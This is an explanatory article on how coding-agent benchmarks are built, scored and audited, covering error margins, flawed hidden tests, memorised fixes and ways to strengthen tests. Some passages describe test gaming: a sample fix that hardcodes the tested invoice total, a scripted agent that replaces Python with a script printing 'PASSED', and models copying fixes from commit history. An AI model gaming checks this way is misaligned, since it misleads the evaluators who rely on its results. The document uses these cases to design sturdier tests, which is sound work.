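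*FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), a benchmark from Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, applies a similar rule. Its score is a weighted total of rubric items, but a solution that fails a blocking criterion gets zero. For its Senior SWE-Bench, Snorkel AI (2026) instead keeps a separate "basic" solve rate that counts only behavioural tests and ignores faults such as bloated code. Separate figures are easier to interpret because a team can see whether an agent gained on correctness or on style.

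### Why Lily and Claude Code each came out ahead

InstaLILY compared Lily with Claude Code, Anthropic's harness, running both on Claude Opus 4.8 at maximum effort. Each agent attempted the 46 tasks three times, for 276 trials in total. Pass@1 is the share of tasks solved in a single attempt, and pass@3 is the share solved in at least one of three.

| Measure | Lily | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour checks, pass@1 | 56% | 49% |
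| Behaviour checks, pass@3 | 71% | 58% |
| Tasks won on behaviour | 11 | 7 |
| Mean combined score | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| Median time per attempt | 9.0 min | 7.6 min |

Lily made the feature work more often, but Claude Code had the higher combined score and used about 15% less input text. InstaLILY doesn't publish the formula for the combined score, but attributes Claude Code's lead to better-rated code quality. The company gives priority to the behaviour checks when they conflict with the combined score. This rule is sensible but favours InstaLILY's own agent, so it matters that the company published both results. A team should choose its main measure before it sees the scores.

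pass@3 flatters an agent whose results vary, because one lucky attempt is enough. It suits a team that can reliably pick the good attempt out of three. For unattended work, pass^3, the share of tasks solved in all three attempts, is more useful. An agent with an independent 50% chance on every task would have a pass@3 of 87.5% and a pass^3 of 12.5%.

InstaLILY also sorted 22 persistently failed tasks by cause. In half of them, the agent had the right logic but missed a detail that the tests required, for example by inventing a field name when the codebase already had one. Some of these failures could be false rejects if the agent had no fair way to find the detail.

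### How precise a solve rate is

The standard error of a solve rate measures how much the rate would typically vary if the evaluator drew another set of similar tasks. If an agent solves a share *p* of *n* tasks, attempting each once, then:

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

At a solve rate of 50%, the standard error is √(0.25 / 46) ≈ 0.074 for InstaLILY's 46 tasks and √(0.25 / 132) ≈ 0.044 for the 132 tasks in Meta's Harvest. A 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score. To compare two agents tested on separate sets of tasks, the evaluator multiplies the standard error by √2, because both scores vary.

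| | 46 tasks | 132 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error of one solve rate | 7.4 points | 4.4 points |
| 95% margin for one solve rate | ±14.4 points | ±8.5 points |
| 95% margin for the difference between two agents on separate tasks | ±20.4 points | ±12.1 points |

Halving the margin of error takes four times as many tasks. A suite of 46 tasks can therefore reveal a large difference between agents but not a small one, unless the evaluator uses a more efficient comparison.

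### What repeated attempts add

In InstaLILY's comparison, 26% of task verdicts changed between attempts by the same agent, even though the equipment had worked properly. To measure the effect on total scores, InstaLILY ran one agent ten times on 14 tasks, repeatedly split those runs into two random halves, and compared the halves. With three attempts per task, the scores from two sets of runs by the same agent could differ by about 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1. For all 46 tasks, InstaLILY estimates a difference of about 0.05.

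The 26% figure provides a rough check. If an agent solves a task with probability *q*, the variance of one attempt is q(1 − q). The chance that three attempts produce both a pass and a failure is:

1 − q³ − (1 − q)³ = 3q(1 − q)

If the 26% refers to such mixed sets of three, which fits the published pass rates, the average variance of an attempt is 0.26 / 3, or about 0.087. For two runs with three attempts at each of 46 tasks, the standard error of the difference is √(2 × 0.087 / 138) ≈ 0.036, which gives a 95% margin of about 0.07. The same calculation for 14 tasks gives a margin of about 0.13. Both margins are slightly wider than InstaLILY's figures.

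These margins are smaller than those in the table. Two runs of one agent use the same tasks, so their scores can differ only through luck within the attempts. The table's margins also include the effect of chance on whether the suite contains unusually easy or hard tasks.

Repeated attempts at the same tasks reduce only the variance from luck within an attempt. At a solve rate of 50%, the total variance of one attempt at a randomly chosen task is 0.25. If 0.087 of that is luck within the attempt, the other 0.163 comes from differences between tasks. Making three attempts at each of 46 tasks, instead of one, reduces the standard error from 7.4 points to 6.5. Making one attempt at each of 138 different tasks takes the same number of runs and reduces it to 4.3.

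A team that wants to know how well an agent handles the team's work in general will therefore learn more from running additional tasks, if it has them, than from repeating the same ones. Repeating tasks is more useful for checking whether a new version of the agent has improved on a fixed set, because both versions then face the same task difficulty.

### Comparing two agents task by task

An evaluator can use the same principle to compare two different agents. An easy task raises both scores and a hard one lowers both, so a paired comparison looks at the difference on each task. With one attempt each, only the tasks that exactly one agent solved affect the result. If the first agent alone solves *b* tasks and the second alone solves *c*, the difference in solve rate is (b − c) / n, and its standard error is:

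√(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n

Suppose two agents disagree on 20 of 132 tasks, with the first agent solving 13 of those and the second solving the other 7. The first leads by 4.5 percentage points, with a standard error of 3.4 points. If the agents had worked on separate tasks, the standard error would have been about 6.2 points. The paired confidence interval still includes zero, so the evaluator can't rule out that the agents are equally good.

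InstaLILY used a paired bootstrap, a method that also works with repeated attempts. A program draws tasks at random from the suite, sometimes drawing the same task more than once, until it has a list of the original length. It keeps the two agents' results for each task together and calculates the difference between the agents on the new list. It does this 10,000 times, and the middle 95% of the differences form the interval.

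Lily led by 13.3 points on pass@3, with an interval from 0.0 to 26.7. Ignoring the pairing would have widened the margin from 13 points either way to about 20. Even with pairing, the lead was borderline, and it weakened when InstaLILY counted one unmeasurable task as a failure for both agents. Claude Code's lead in combined score was also within the range of chance. InstaLILY therefore withdrew its claim that either agent was ahead and called both results "leans, not leads".

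### The gain of 0.14 that disappeared

InstaLILY next used the suite to improve its harness without changing the model. A language model read transcripts of failed runs and proposed one change at a time, and a fixed program tested each proposal. To save money, InstaLILY ran these experiments on GPT-5.5 instead of Opus 4.8, the model Lily normally uses. InstaLILY hasn't measured whether the improvements carry over to Opus.

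The first round used 14 tasks on which the agent scored poorly but had room to improve. Each of the three proposals added text to the prompt. One, a checklist for satisfying hidden graders, raised the score by 0.14. InstaLILY then ran the same prompt five more times per task, and the score was 0.01 below the original. Scores fell again on all three tasks that the checklist had apparently solved.

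InstaLILY attributes the lost gain to chance. Anyone who tests several changes and keeps the one with the highest score tends to pick a lucky run. InstaLILY tested 15 changes. If none of them had any effect, and each independently had a 2.5% chance of exceeding +0.11 by luck, the chance that at least one would do so is 1 − 0.975¹⁵, or about 32%. InstaLILY therefore doesn't accept a gain until it appears again in runs that weren't used to choose the change.

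Rerunning the same tasks reveals lucky scores but not overfitting, in which a change helps on those tasks and nowhere else. Suppose three of the 14 tasks depend on a field called `customer_ref`, and someone who has read the transcripts adds a reminder about it to the prompt. The score would rise and stay up in every new run, although the agent would be no better at other work. Even if nobody outside the company ever sees the private suite, each tuning decision based on its tasks makes the scores a little less representative of performance on new work.

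In its second round, InstaLILY changed the harness's code instead of adding advice to the prompt. When the agent tried to finish, the harness made it run the less obvious case, search the codebase for every name it had introduced, and check each requirement. This raised the pass rate on the 14 tasks from 0.11 to 0.24, and the gain held over ten runs. The result suggests that agents could have found at least some of the missed names by searching.

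### A codebase kept out of tuning

InstaLILY tested for overfitting on 20 tasks from a codebase it had not used for tuning. The codebase had appeared in the earlier comparison with Claude Code, but nobody had used its scores or transcripts to choose a change. InstaLILY wrote new tests for the tasks and set the measure and the decision rule before the first run. It then ran the original and improved harnesses five times each on every task.

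The improved harness solved 11 of the 20 tasks at least once, compared with 8 for the original. The mean score rose by 0.063 from 0.42, about half the gain on the tuning tasks. Seven tasks improved, two got worse and eleven stayed the same. The 95% interval for the gain, −0.002 to +0.130, just includes zero. A cruder calculation, which ignores the size of the changes, gives weaker evidence of a gain. If each of the nine changed tasks had been equally likely to improve or get worse, seven or more would have improved about 9% of the time.

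The untouched codebase therefore provides only some evidence that the review step helps on new tasks. Because it shares a template with the codebases used for tuning, it provides little evidence about unrelated software. A team with a single repository could instead set aside a component or its most recent changes. In either case, if the team checks the reserved tasks after every change and keeps whatever scores best, those tasks gradually become part of the tuning set and stop working as a safeguard.

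### Ramp SWE-Bench and PACE-Bench

Other companies use private suites mainly to choose models. Databricks (2026) tested coding agents on its codebase of several million lines to balance cost against performance. In June 2026, the financial software company Ramp released results from Ramp SWE-Bench, which it built from its own engineering problems. The Ben's Bites newsletter *Bye bye Fable* summarises the ranking as Claude Fable 5 first, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 roughly level, and Opus 4.8 behind them. Each step up cost about 1.5 times as much.

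Ben's Bites gives no number of tasks or margin of error for this ranking, and on a suite the size of InstaLILY's, a gap of several points could easily be chance. Even a reliable difference might reflect Ramp's code or harness, so the ranking alone is a weak reason to avoid upgrading from Opus 4.7 to 4.8. The cost of each step is probably a safer guide than the exact order, since a team can weigh it against the gain it measures on its own tasks.

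PACE-Bench, a suite from the Chinese online retailer Alibaba, has much larger tasks. *When Coding Agents Outpace Review* (Liu, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 43 tasks in which the agent has to implement a complete product requirements document. The median reference fix changes 1,465 lines in 15 files. In 32 of the tasks, the developer had clarified the request in later messages, which the researchers merged into one final document. Meta excluded such sessions from Harvest. Merging the messages keeps these tasks in the suite but doesn't test how an agent responds to correction.

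Liu and colleagues grade each task against a list of specific requirements called Code Points. The suite has 750 in total. One pass extracts required behaviour from the document without access to any code. Another lists what the reference fix changed, without inferring why. A further step compares the two lists and removes incidental edits, and then experts in the relevant business area check every remaining point. Names that appear only in the generated code can't become requirements.

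The grader reads the agent's code instead of running it, because rebuilding all the services and data needed for full tests would be expensive. It first looks for clear violations of explicit rules, then follows calls between functions to find the code relevant to each point. Finally, Claude Opus 4.8 judges each condition and cites its evidence. A point earns full credit if covered, half if partly covered and none if missing:

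score = 100 × Σ(weight × credit) / Σ(weight)

The weights reflect each point's business importance and how directly the grader can check it. A task counts as completely delivered if it scores at least 95 and has no missing points.

A grader that reads code may reward plausible names. One type of control patch in the study defined the expected classes and functions but left their bodies empty, like `round_once`. These patches scored 4.03 out of 100, compared with 98.35 for the reference fixes.

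Three technical reviewers also rechecked all 750 verdicts for one run of the model Qwen3.7-Max, and the grader matched their consensus on 95.2%. The reviewers could see the grader's verdicts and evidence, which may have raised the agreement. The check covered only one model's code, so the grader could be less accurate on code written in another style.

GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest mean score, 78.1, but completely delivered only 6 of the 43 tasks. Partial credit separates agents that would all score near zero under a strict pass mark, but most of the partial solutions would still need work before release. Four other models scored between 61.0 and 63.1, with standard errors of about 4 points, so the suite can't rank them. The suite checks 750 points, but points in the same task tend to succeed or fail together, so Liu and colleagues are right to calculate their standard errors from the 43 tasks.

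They also separated variation in the agent from variation in the grader. Over three runs of the same task, Qwen3.7-Max's score had an average standard deviation of 8.8 points. When the grader reassessed the same code three times, the average standard deviation was 2.4 points. Averaging over 43 tasks reduces the agent's variation to about 1.3 points, well below the standard error of 3.5 points that comes from having so few tasks. As with InstaLILY's suite, the number of tasks limits precision more than the number of attempts does.

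Liu and colleagues also used the suite to improve Alibaba's harness. Over three releases running on Opus 4.5, the mean score rose from 59.4 to 63.0. If Opus varies between runs as much as Qwen did, the difference between two runs of the same harness has a standard deviation of about 1.9 points, so the 3.6-point gain is borderline. Engineers had also studied failures on the same 43 tasks they used to test each release, with none held out. Between February and August, the monthly median share of agent-written code that developers adopted rose from 65% to 86%. A better harness may have contributed to this, but so may other changes to the platform or to how developers used it.

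## OpenAI's audits of two public benchmarks: tests that reject right answers and accept wrong ones

Most of the private suites described so far take their tests from merged changes, and their builders have published little about how often those tests are wrong. The evidence on test errors is better for SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro, because anyone can read the tests for their public tasks and regrade agents' changes. OpenAI audited both benchmarks in 2026 and eventually advised against using either. It has an interest in the result because it sells coding models that compete on these benchmarks, but independent researchers have found the same kinds of flaw.

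### The February audit of SWE-bench Verified

To build SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI had three engineers review each of 1,699 SWE-bench tasks, and kept 500. By early 2026 progress had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or the tasks.

OpenAI selected the 138 tasks that its o3 model didn't solve consistently over 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task independently, and another team rechecked every flaw they reported. They found material flaws in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%). In 49 tasks the tests required particular implementation details, in 26 they checked for behaviour that the request didn't mention, and 7 had other problems.

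The 59.4% applies only to the 138 tasks OpenAI reviewed in this audit. Tests that reject correct solutions cause failures, so they are overrepresented among tasks that a model often fails. OpenAI didn't review the other 362 tasks in this audit, so it shows only that at least 82 of the 500 tasks, or 16.4%, are flawed. An agent that failed all 82 could score at most 83.6%, not far above the level where progress had slowed.

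In an earlier report for Epoch AI, Brand and Denain looked at an even harder group, the 85 tasks that none of the top five submissions solved. They inspected 40 of these and judged 14 invalid, which suggests that invalid tasks from this group alone make up about 6% of the benchmark.

In its study of maintainers' reviews, METR assumed that maintainers would reject every change that failed the tests, partly because engineers had already screened out tests that reject valid fixes. OpenAI's audit makes that assumption doubtful. If maintainers would have merged some of the failing changes, METR underestimated how much agent-written code is good enough to merge.

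### Fixes that models knew from memory

GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had classed as almost impossible. The tests for one of them, a Django task, require a new parameter named `edit_only`, which the request doesn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning referred to a Django parameter of that name, "maybe added around 4.1 or 4.2".

To look for more cases, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about every task in the benchmark. OpenAI gave GPT-5 the request, the reference fix and the tests, and allowed it up to 15 turns to draw out details. A judge model rated how much each reply revealed, and a second judge checked that GPT-5 hadn't revealed the answer in its questions.

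All three models reproduced material from some tasks. Given part of one sentence from a Django request, GPT-5.2 wrote the key lines of the reference fix. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment and four lines of code that a fix to astropy had deleted. Given only a task's identifier, Gemini 3 Flash described the problem and gave the corrected pattern for checking usernames.

OpenAI doesn't report how many tasks each model could reproduce, so these examples prove that the models had seen some fixes but don't show how much this raised their scores. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026) describes a more gradual test. Experts split each request into pieces and reveal them one at a time, from broad to specific, to a model that can't open the repository. The experimenters record whether the model recalls nothing useful, the affected files or names, the logic of the fix, or its exact code. An organisation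 could use the same method to look for leaks from a private suite.

Recalling a task from training helps an agent most when the tests are too strict. Solving the stated problem isn't enough to pass a test that checks for a detail the task description omits. Aggarwal and Hu (2026) write in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* that an agent that passes such a test has guessed the detail, inferred it from the repository or recalled it from training.

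Suppose a benchmark has 80 fair tasks and 20 that require a name the task doesn't state, and two agents each solve 64 of the fair ones. If one agent guesses two of the names and the other remembers ten, they score 66% and 74%, although they are equally good at programming. OpenAI found evidence that models do better on problems they have seen, because they have information needed to pass the underspecified tests.

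### The July audit of SWE-bench Pro

In February OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. When it questioned models about that benchmark, it found fewer and milder signs of memorisation, and no model could produce a complete reference fix. But Ganhotra (2026) points out in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that by April, OpenAI's launch material for GPT-5.5 carried a note beside its SWE-bench Pro score about evidence of memorisation.

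OpenAI then audited the 731 public tasks, on which the best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automated filter checked the requests, tests and agents' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. Two separate reviews followed.

In the first, investigator agents built on Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, examined each flagged task several times. They could read the whole repository, run the tests and study how other agents had failed. This helped them tell real gaps in a request from details that a developer could learn from nearby code. A researcher then read their summaries and made the final decision, classing 200 tasks (27.4% of the benchmark) as broken.

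In the second, five software engineers reviewed each task. They formed their own view from the request, tests and reference fix before looking at the filter's analysis, and passed disagreements on for further review. They classed 249 tasks (34.1%) as broken. OpenAI's estimate of about 30% lies between the two results. Unlike the February figure, it applies to the whole benchmark, but it relies on the assumption that the 445 tasks the filter didn't flag are sound.

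The categories chosen by the agents and the engineers overlapped in 74% of cases. Engineers more often gave a task several labels. The two reviews differed most over low-coverage tests, which check too little of the requested behaviour. Low coverage was the engineers' most common label for 9.4% of the benchmark (about 69 tasks), while the agent review found it in 4.1% (about 30).

Both reviews probably missed many weak tests. The filter relied partly on records of failed attempts. A task whose tests accept almost anything produces few failures, so it could easily be among the 445 that nobody reviewed.

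A random sample avoids this problem. In May 2026, Datacurve compared SWE-bench Pro with its own DeepSWE benchmark, using 30 random tasks, ten model configurations and three attempts each. CodingFleet, a software vendor, reports that SWE-bench Pro's tests wrongly accepted 8.5% of the code changes and wrongly rejected 24.0%, compared with 0.3% and 1.1% for DeepSWE. Datacurve was promoting a rival benchmark and used a language model to judge which changes were correct, so the exact rates are somewhat uncertain.

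OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro on 8 July, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*. OpenAI stood to gain from the change, since Codex with GPT-5.5 had scored only 31 points on SWE-bench Pro, compared with 64 to 84 on other tests, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro from its coding index in June, because some models copied fixes from the commit history. OpenAI didn't publish its verdict on each task, as Ganhotra points out, so outsiders can't check the 30% figure directly.

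### Four ways a task can misjudge an agent

The earlier pylint and sympy tasks are OpenAI's examples of tests that are too narrow and too broad. The table below adds another example of each from Aggarwal and Hu. Its example of a weak test comes from *Longtail-SWE* (2026), a benchmark of less widely used programming languages, and its example of a misleading request comes from OpenAI's July audit.

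| Flaw | What the request asks for | What the hidden tests check | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test too narrow | A Django date field should not crash when someone submits a huge year | The field returns exactly `0-0-0` | Rejects a fix that returns the submitted values, as the field already does for other invalid dates |
| Test too broad | A Django filter should join ordinary text to "lazy" text, which Django produces only when needed | Two lazy whole numbers can also be added | Rejects a fix made inside the filter |
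| Test too weak | Correct handling of errors across several versions of a protocol | Only five error types from one version | Accepts an incomplete change |
| Misleading request | Entries in a table of contents, with examples that start with one space | Entries start with two spaces | Rejects a change that follows the examples |

A test that is too broad and a request that is too short can be the same fault. OpenAI called its second category "wide tests" in February and "underspecified prompts" in July. *Relic* (2026) gives a useful rule: "test instances may be hidden, but task requirements should not be". If a request asks for JSON and CSV support, a hidden test can fairly use an unusual JSON file but not a YAML file, because the request never mentions YAML.

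Some requirements are so obvious that nobody writes them down. To identify them, *TestJack* (2026) counts how many of the tested models miss each unstated requirement. If more than half do, it classes the requirement as ambiguous. Each model counts once, however many times it attempted the task. A person should still check the result, because models can misread a task in the same way.

### How common unstated requirements are

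Aggarwal and Hu measured this fault across both benchmarks. They asked two language models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, whether the tests would accept every correct fix by competent developers who had read the request but not the tests or the original fix. Each model scored a task's fail-to-pass tests from 1 (they check only what the request describes) to 4 (they depend on how the original fix was written). A task counted as overly strict if both models scored its tests 3 or higher.

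On 206 tasks with known answers, this method caught 89% of the overly strict ones and wrongly flagged 4% of the sound ones. On the full benchmarks, it flagged 117 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified (23%) and 258 of the 731 in SWE-bench Pro (35%). The SWE-bench Pro figure is less certain because Aggarwal and Hu had no tasks from that benchmark that were known to be sound, so they couldn't measure false alarms on it.

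The top 30 submissions to SWE-bench Verified solved 31% of the flagged tasks on average and 88% of the others. Hard tasks were more likely to have overly strict tests, but difficulty doesn't explain the whole gap:

| Engineers' estimate of time to fix | Tasks | Flagged | Solve rate, flagged | Solve rate, others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 15 minutes | 194 | 13% | 41% | 93% |
| 15 minutes to 1 hour | 261 | 25% | 32% | 85% |
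| Over 1 hour | 45 | 58% | 16% | 68% |

Because a low solve rate doesn't prove that the failed changes were correct, Aggarwal and Hu had Claude Opus 5.5 loosen the flagged requirements. They then regraded 2,186 changes that had failed only the fail-to-pass tests, and 61% passed.

Loosening any test makes it accept more changes, so they also had the model loosen tests on tasks that neither judge had flagged. On those tasks, 29% of the failed changes then passed, most of them on five tasks. In four of those five, the changes they inspected fixed the reported case but missed a related one that the original test had rightly covered. Loosening a test to remove false rejects can therefore introduce false accepts. The 61% is best read as an upper limit on the share of correct changes, particularly since the model that loosened the tests was also one of the two judges.

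If all the changes that passed after loosening were correct, each of the 30 submissions would gain between 33 and 60 tasks, and 28 of them would change rank, by up to ten places. The ranks would shift this much partly because the scores were close to begin with. The submissions had originally solved between 353 and 396 tasks, a range of 43, while the median gain was 45.

Dong et al. (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, found that neighbouring agents in the top ten were at most 1.4 points apart. They corrected the opposite error, accepting wrong changes, by using stricter tests. Removing the same share of passes at random reversed about as many rankings as the stricter tests did. Small changes in rank after a correction are therefore weak evidence that one agent is better than another.

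Stricter tests also show how many wrong solutions the benchmark accepts. The tests in *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) rejected 19.8% of the changes from the top 30 agents that the original tests had passed (2,184 of 11,041). Dong et al. put the share at 17.7% for the median agent.

The two kinds of error can partly cancel in the overall score. A typical top-30 submission solved about 373 of the 500 tasks. Removing 17.7% of those subtracts about 66, and the median gain from loosened tests adds 45, for a total of 352. The solve rate falls only from 74.6% to 70.4%, but 111 verdicts change. Neither correction is exact, so these numbers are only a rough guide.

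### Finding the faults in a private suite

A private suite built from merged changes will also have overly strict tests. Models are unlikely to remember its fixes, but an agent that retrieves a fix during a run also learns any names that the tests require but the task doesn't state. Overly strict tests therefore increase the advantage an agent can gain from a leak in the sandbox.

The tasks that every agent fails are the best place to start looking for overly strict tests. Aggarwal and Hu flagged 85% of the tasks that none of the top 30 submissions had solved, but only 5% of the tasks that at least 90% of those submissions had solved. Checking failed tasks won't reveal weak tests, so someone also has to read the changes that passed, as Google's reviewers did.

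Language models can do much of the first reading cheaply. Aggarwal and Hu spent $94 to judge more than 1,300 tasks with both models, or about seven cents a task. But when they replaced their detailed prompt with a single paragraph, the judges caught 72% of the overly strict tasks among those used for development, down from 81%.

*Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* (2026) describes a Django task whose tests require a warning with exact wording that the request never gives. A model rated these tests adequate until it received a general rule, drawn from earlier human reviews, that tests shouldn't impose unstated details.

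Using a commercial model for this review also sends the hidden tests to its provider, a disclosure that Arjmandi's separate grading avoided. A company that uses an open-weight model instead should first test it on tasks its engineers have already judged.

### State the name, loosen the test or drop the task

For the invoice test that calls `round_once`, the evaluator can **state the name** in the request by adding "Put the rounding in a function called `round_once`." This is the quickest repair, and it suits names that other code will use, since a real request would probably mention them. But each added name reveals part of the original design.

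SWE-bench Pro's requests already include many such details. *Between Spoilers and Guesswork* (2026) counts an average of 17.2 disclosed names per task. Its own method discloses only the names through which the tests and the solution interact, an average of 1.2 per task. On SWE-bench Pro, giving fewer names lowered solve rates, especially for open-source models, though a name can help an agent even when the tests don't require it. On 40 Java tasks, however, one model solved 13 with the shorter hints and between 12 and 15 with longer ones.

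The evaluator can **loosen the test**. For example, if the `round_once` test is rewritten to call `invoice_total` and expect €3.43, it accepts any correct design. A test can also check an error's type instead of its exact message, or compare two lists ignoring order. In one *Longtail-SWE* task, the tests rightly required the software to accept a description in one text format, but also required it to convert descriptions from another. Once the tests no longer required the conversion, three attempts by an Opus model passed.

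Aggarwal and Hu accepted a loosened test only if the old code still failed it, the reference fix passed it, and every change that had solved the original task still did so. A test can meet all three conditions and still be too loose. One of their rewritten pylint tests would accept `/tmp/pylint` as the data directory, although the request doesn't support that location. Evaluators should also confirm that the new test rejects at least one plausible wrong fix.

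**Dropping the task** is the safest choice when the tests check almost nothing except how the author wrote the fix. *SWE-sweep* (2026), a benchmark of finding and fixing bugs, rejects such tasks. One rejected task had tests that import `_r_quote`, a helper function that the original fix happened to introduce.

But dropping every suspicious task would make a suite easier. In SWE-bench Verified, it would remove 26 of the 45 tasks that engineers expected to take more than an hour, but only 26 of the 194 shortest ones. A team with few large tasks has good reason to repair those first and drop only the ones it can't repair.

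A misleading request needs a different fix, because loosening the test could make it accept behaviour that the developer never wanted. The evaluator has to find out whether the request or the test is right and correct the other. With a private suite, the developer who made the original change can often answer that question.

Rejected tasks can still help detect leaks, even if they are left out of the score. If a test requires an arbitrary internal name that neither the request nor the old code suggests, an agent has little chance of passing it honestly, so a pass is a good reason to read the trajectory and look for a leak.

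## ExpertCrowd-SWE: strengthening tests with deliberately bad and unusual solutions

An organisation can have engineers write the request, the solution and the tests together, instead of repairing tests that came with a merged change. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes 100 tasks made this way at Toptal, a company that supplies freelance engineers and has an interest in showing that expert-written tasks are better than mined ones. The paper's most useful idea for a private suite is to check the tests with deliberately bad and deliberately unusual solutions.

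Each author chooses a project they know well and drafts a request and a grading plan, which a reviewer must approve before the author builds anything. The author then writes the reference fix, confirms that it scores 100% and the untouched code scores 0%, and has Claude Opus 5 attempt the task five times. If all five attempts score zero, someone has to check the task, because a broken grader would also produce zeros. Authors may use AI to set up the environment, but not to come up with the idea or write the reference fix. They may not use a bug that already has a public fix.

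The requests are short, with a median of 148 words, while the median reference fix changes 471 lines. Of the 100 tasks, 98 are new changes to public open-source projects, so models may have been trained on the code but not the solution. Toptal has published 24 tasks and keeps 76 private.

Toptal's sandbox is offline and hides later commits, but it contains the reference fix and the hidden tests in a folder that the agent's account can't read. A flaw that gave the agent administrator rights would expose both. Arjmandi's arrangement is safer because it keeps the answers off the agent's machine.

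### Partial credit with limits

Each task has a list of weighted criteria, typically about ten, and most of them run the software through its public interface. Language models judge less than 1% of the benchmark's total weight. Some criteria are blockers, which cap the score if they fail. Fourteen tasks also have gates, conditions that carry no weight but reduce the score to zero if they fail, such as leaving the repository's own tests unedited. If *c* is the result on a criterion, from 0 to 1, and *w* is its weight, then:

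- score = 0, if any gate fails
- score = the smaller of Σ(w × c) and the cap, if a blocker fails
- score = Σ(w × c), otherwise

A change that meets criteria worth 0.8 but fails a blocker with a cap of 0.6 therefore scores 0.6. If it also fails a gate, it scores 0.

### Control patches between the two extremes

The software that builds each sandbox grades three control patches and stops if any result is wrong. The reference fix must score 1 and meet every criterion. The untouched code and a change that only adds a comment must both score 0 and fail every criterion. The comment-only change catches a grader that gives credit merely because the agent edited something.

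Under this rule, a check that an old feature still works can't be a weighted criterion by itself, because it passes on the untouched code. It has to be a gate or part of a criterion that also tests the new behaviour. Only 14 tasks have gates, so some of the others may not penalise damage to existing features.

Real submissions usually fall somewhere between a perfect fix and no fix. For some tasks, the authors therefore wrote further control patches, shown here with examples for the invoice task:

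| Control patch | Example | Required verdict | Tasks that have one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alternative | Rounds correctly without a new helper function | Pass | 35 |
| Lazy | Corrects only invoices with exactly two lines | Low score | 42 |
| Adversarial | Recognises the tested invoice and returns the expected total | Fail | 30 |

Alternative patches reveal when a grader rejects a correct solution, and lazy and adversarial patches reveal when it accepts an incorrect one. More than half of the tasks have none of these three kinds of patch, and 65 have no alternative solution, so nobody has shown that the graders for those 65 accept a second correct design. Vrdoljak and colleagues plan to have an independent judge check the graders on a sample of agents' runs.

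An adversarial control can also attack the harness. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) describes Scale AI's revision of its own benchmark, which included a scripted agent that changed no source code but replaced the Python program with a script that prints "PASSED". The original harness graded work in the agent's own sandbox and gave this agent full marks.

### What the seven models scored

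Vrdoljak and colleagues ran each model five times on each task in October 2026:

| Model | Mean score and 95% margin | Runs with full credit | Tasks with full credit at least once | Tasks with full credit every time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67.3 ± 4.7 | 26.6% | 47 | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 63.7 ± 5.5 | 23.4% | 36 | 15 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 46.5 ± 3.7 | 8.6% | 25 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 40.0 ± 4.3 | 3.8% | 9 | 1 |
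| Qwen 3.8 Max | 33.5 ± 3.3 | 1.0% | 5 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 32.5 ± 3.7 | 3.0% | 9 | 0 |
| Grok 4.6 | 32.2 ± 3.5 | 1.0% | 4 | 0 |

Opus's lead over Astra could be chance, since the paired interval runs from −1.4 to +9.7 points. Opus got full credit at least once on more tasks, but Astra got it more consistently. Gemini is ahead of the three models below it on partial credit, a lead that would be hard to see from full-credit rates of 1% to 4%.

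Failed blockers lowered the scores of 7.8% of runs, and failed gates reduced the scores of another 2.3% to zero. Without these rules, Opus would have scored 3.7 points higher, and the models would have ranked in the same order.

Toptal chose the final 100 tasks because they were hard for current models. Selecting tasks this way probably raises the share with faulty grading, as in OpenAI's February audit. On one task, adding an export format to a compiler, all seven models scored between 2.3% and 2.7%, so its grader is worth checking again.

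Toptal also repeated runs that reached the limit on steps or output, and left the original runs out of the scores. Gemini had 55 such runs and Opus had 27. A developer would usually consider these runs failures, so the two models' scores may be slightly too high.

### Strengthening the tests for one function

The invoice task shows how to strengthen a weak set of tests. With prices in cents, the reference fix could be:

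```python
def invoice_total(lines):
    net = sum(lines)
    return net + (net + 5) // 10
```

The `//` operator divides and drops the remainder, so adding 5 first rounds the 10% tax to the nearest cent. Suppose the request quotes the customer's invoice of three items at €1.04. An agent could then fake the fix:

```python
def invoice_total(lines):
    if lines == [104, 104, 104]:
        return 343
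    return sum(line + (line + 5) // 10 for line in lines)
```

The last line is the old, faulty calculation, but this version still passes both hidden tests because it returns €3.43 for the customer's invoice and €22.00 for the single line at €20.00. Public benchmarks have had tests as weak as these. Dan and colleagues describe a task in which an agent had to add a cache to the program flipt. The tests covered only the error cases, so a cache could pass without ever storing or returning anything.

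The evaluator can begin with boundary and negative cases. A boundary case uses an input close to the point where the result should change. For example, three items at €1.06 should come to €3.50, but the fake returns €3.51. Another boundary case is an empty invoice, which should come to zero. A negative case checks that the program rejects bad input, such as a price containing letters, which should still cause an error instead of counting as zero.

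The next things to check are **side effects and unchanged behaviour**. A solution might merge the three lines into one inside the list it receives. The total would be right, but the printed invoice would lose two items. To catch this, the test can copy the list beforehand and compare the two afterwards. It should also run other functions that depend on the changed one. *Probe to Generate* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a Django fix that changes the output of `escape()`, which another function, `urlize()`, has to read. One agent updated only `escape()` and passed, because no test ran the two together.

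A **property-based test** generates many random inputs and checks a rule that should hold for all of them. Here the total must be within half a cent of the net amount plus 10%. In whole cents, that means:

|10 × total − 11 × net| ≤ 5

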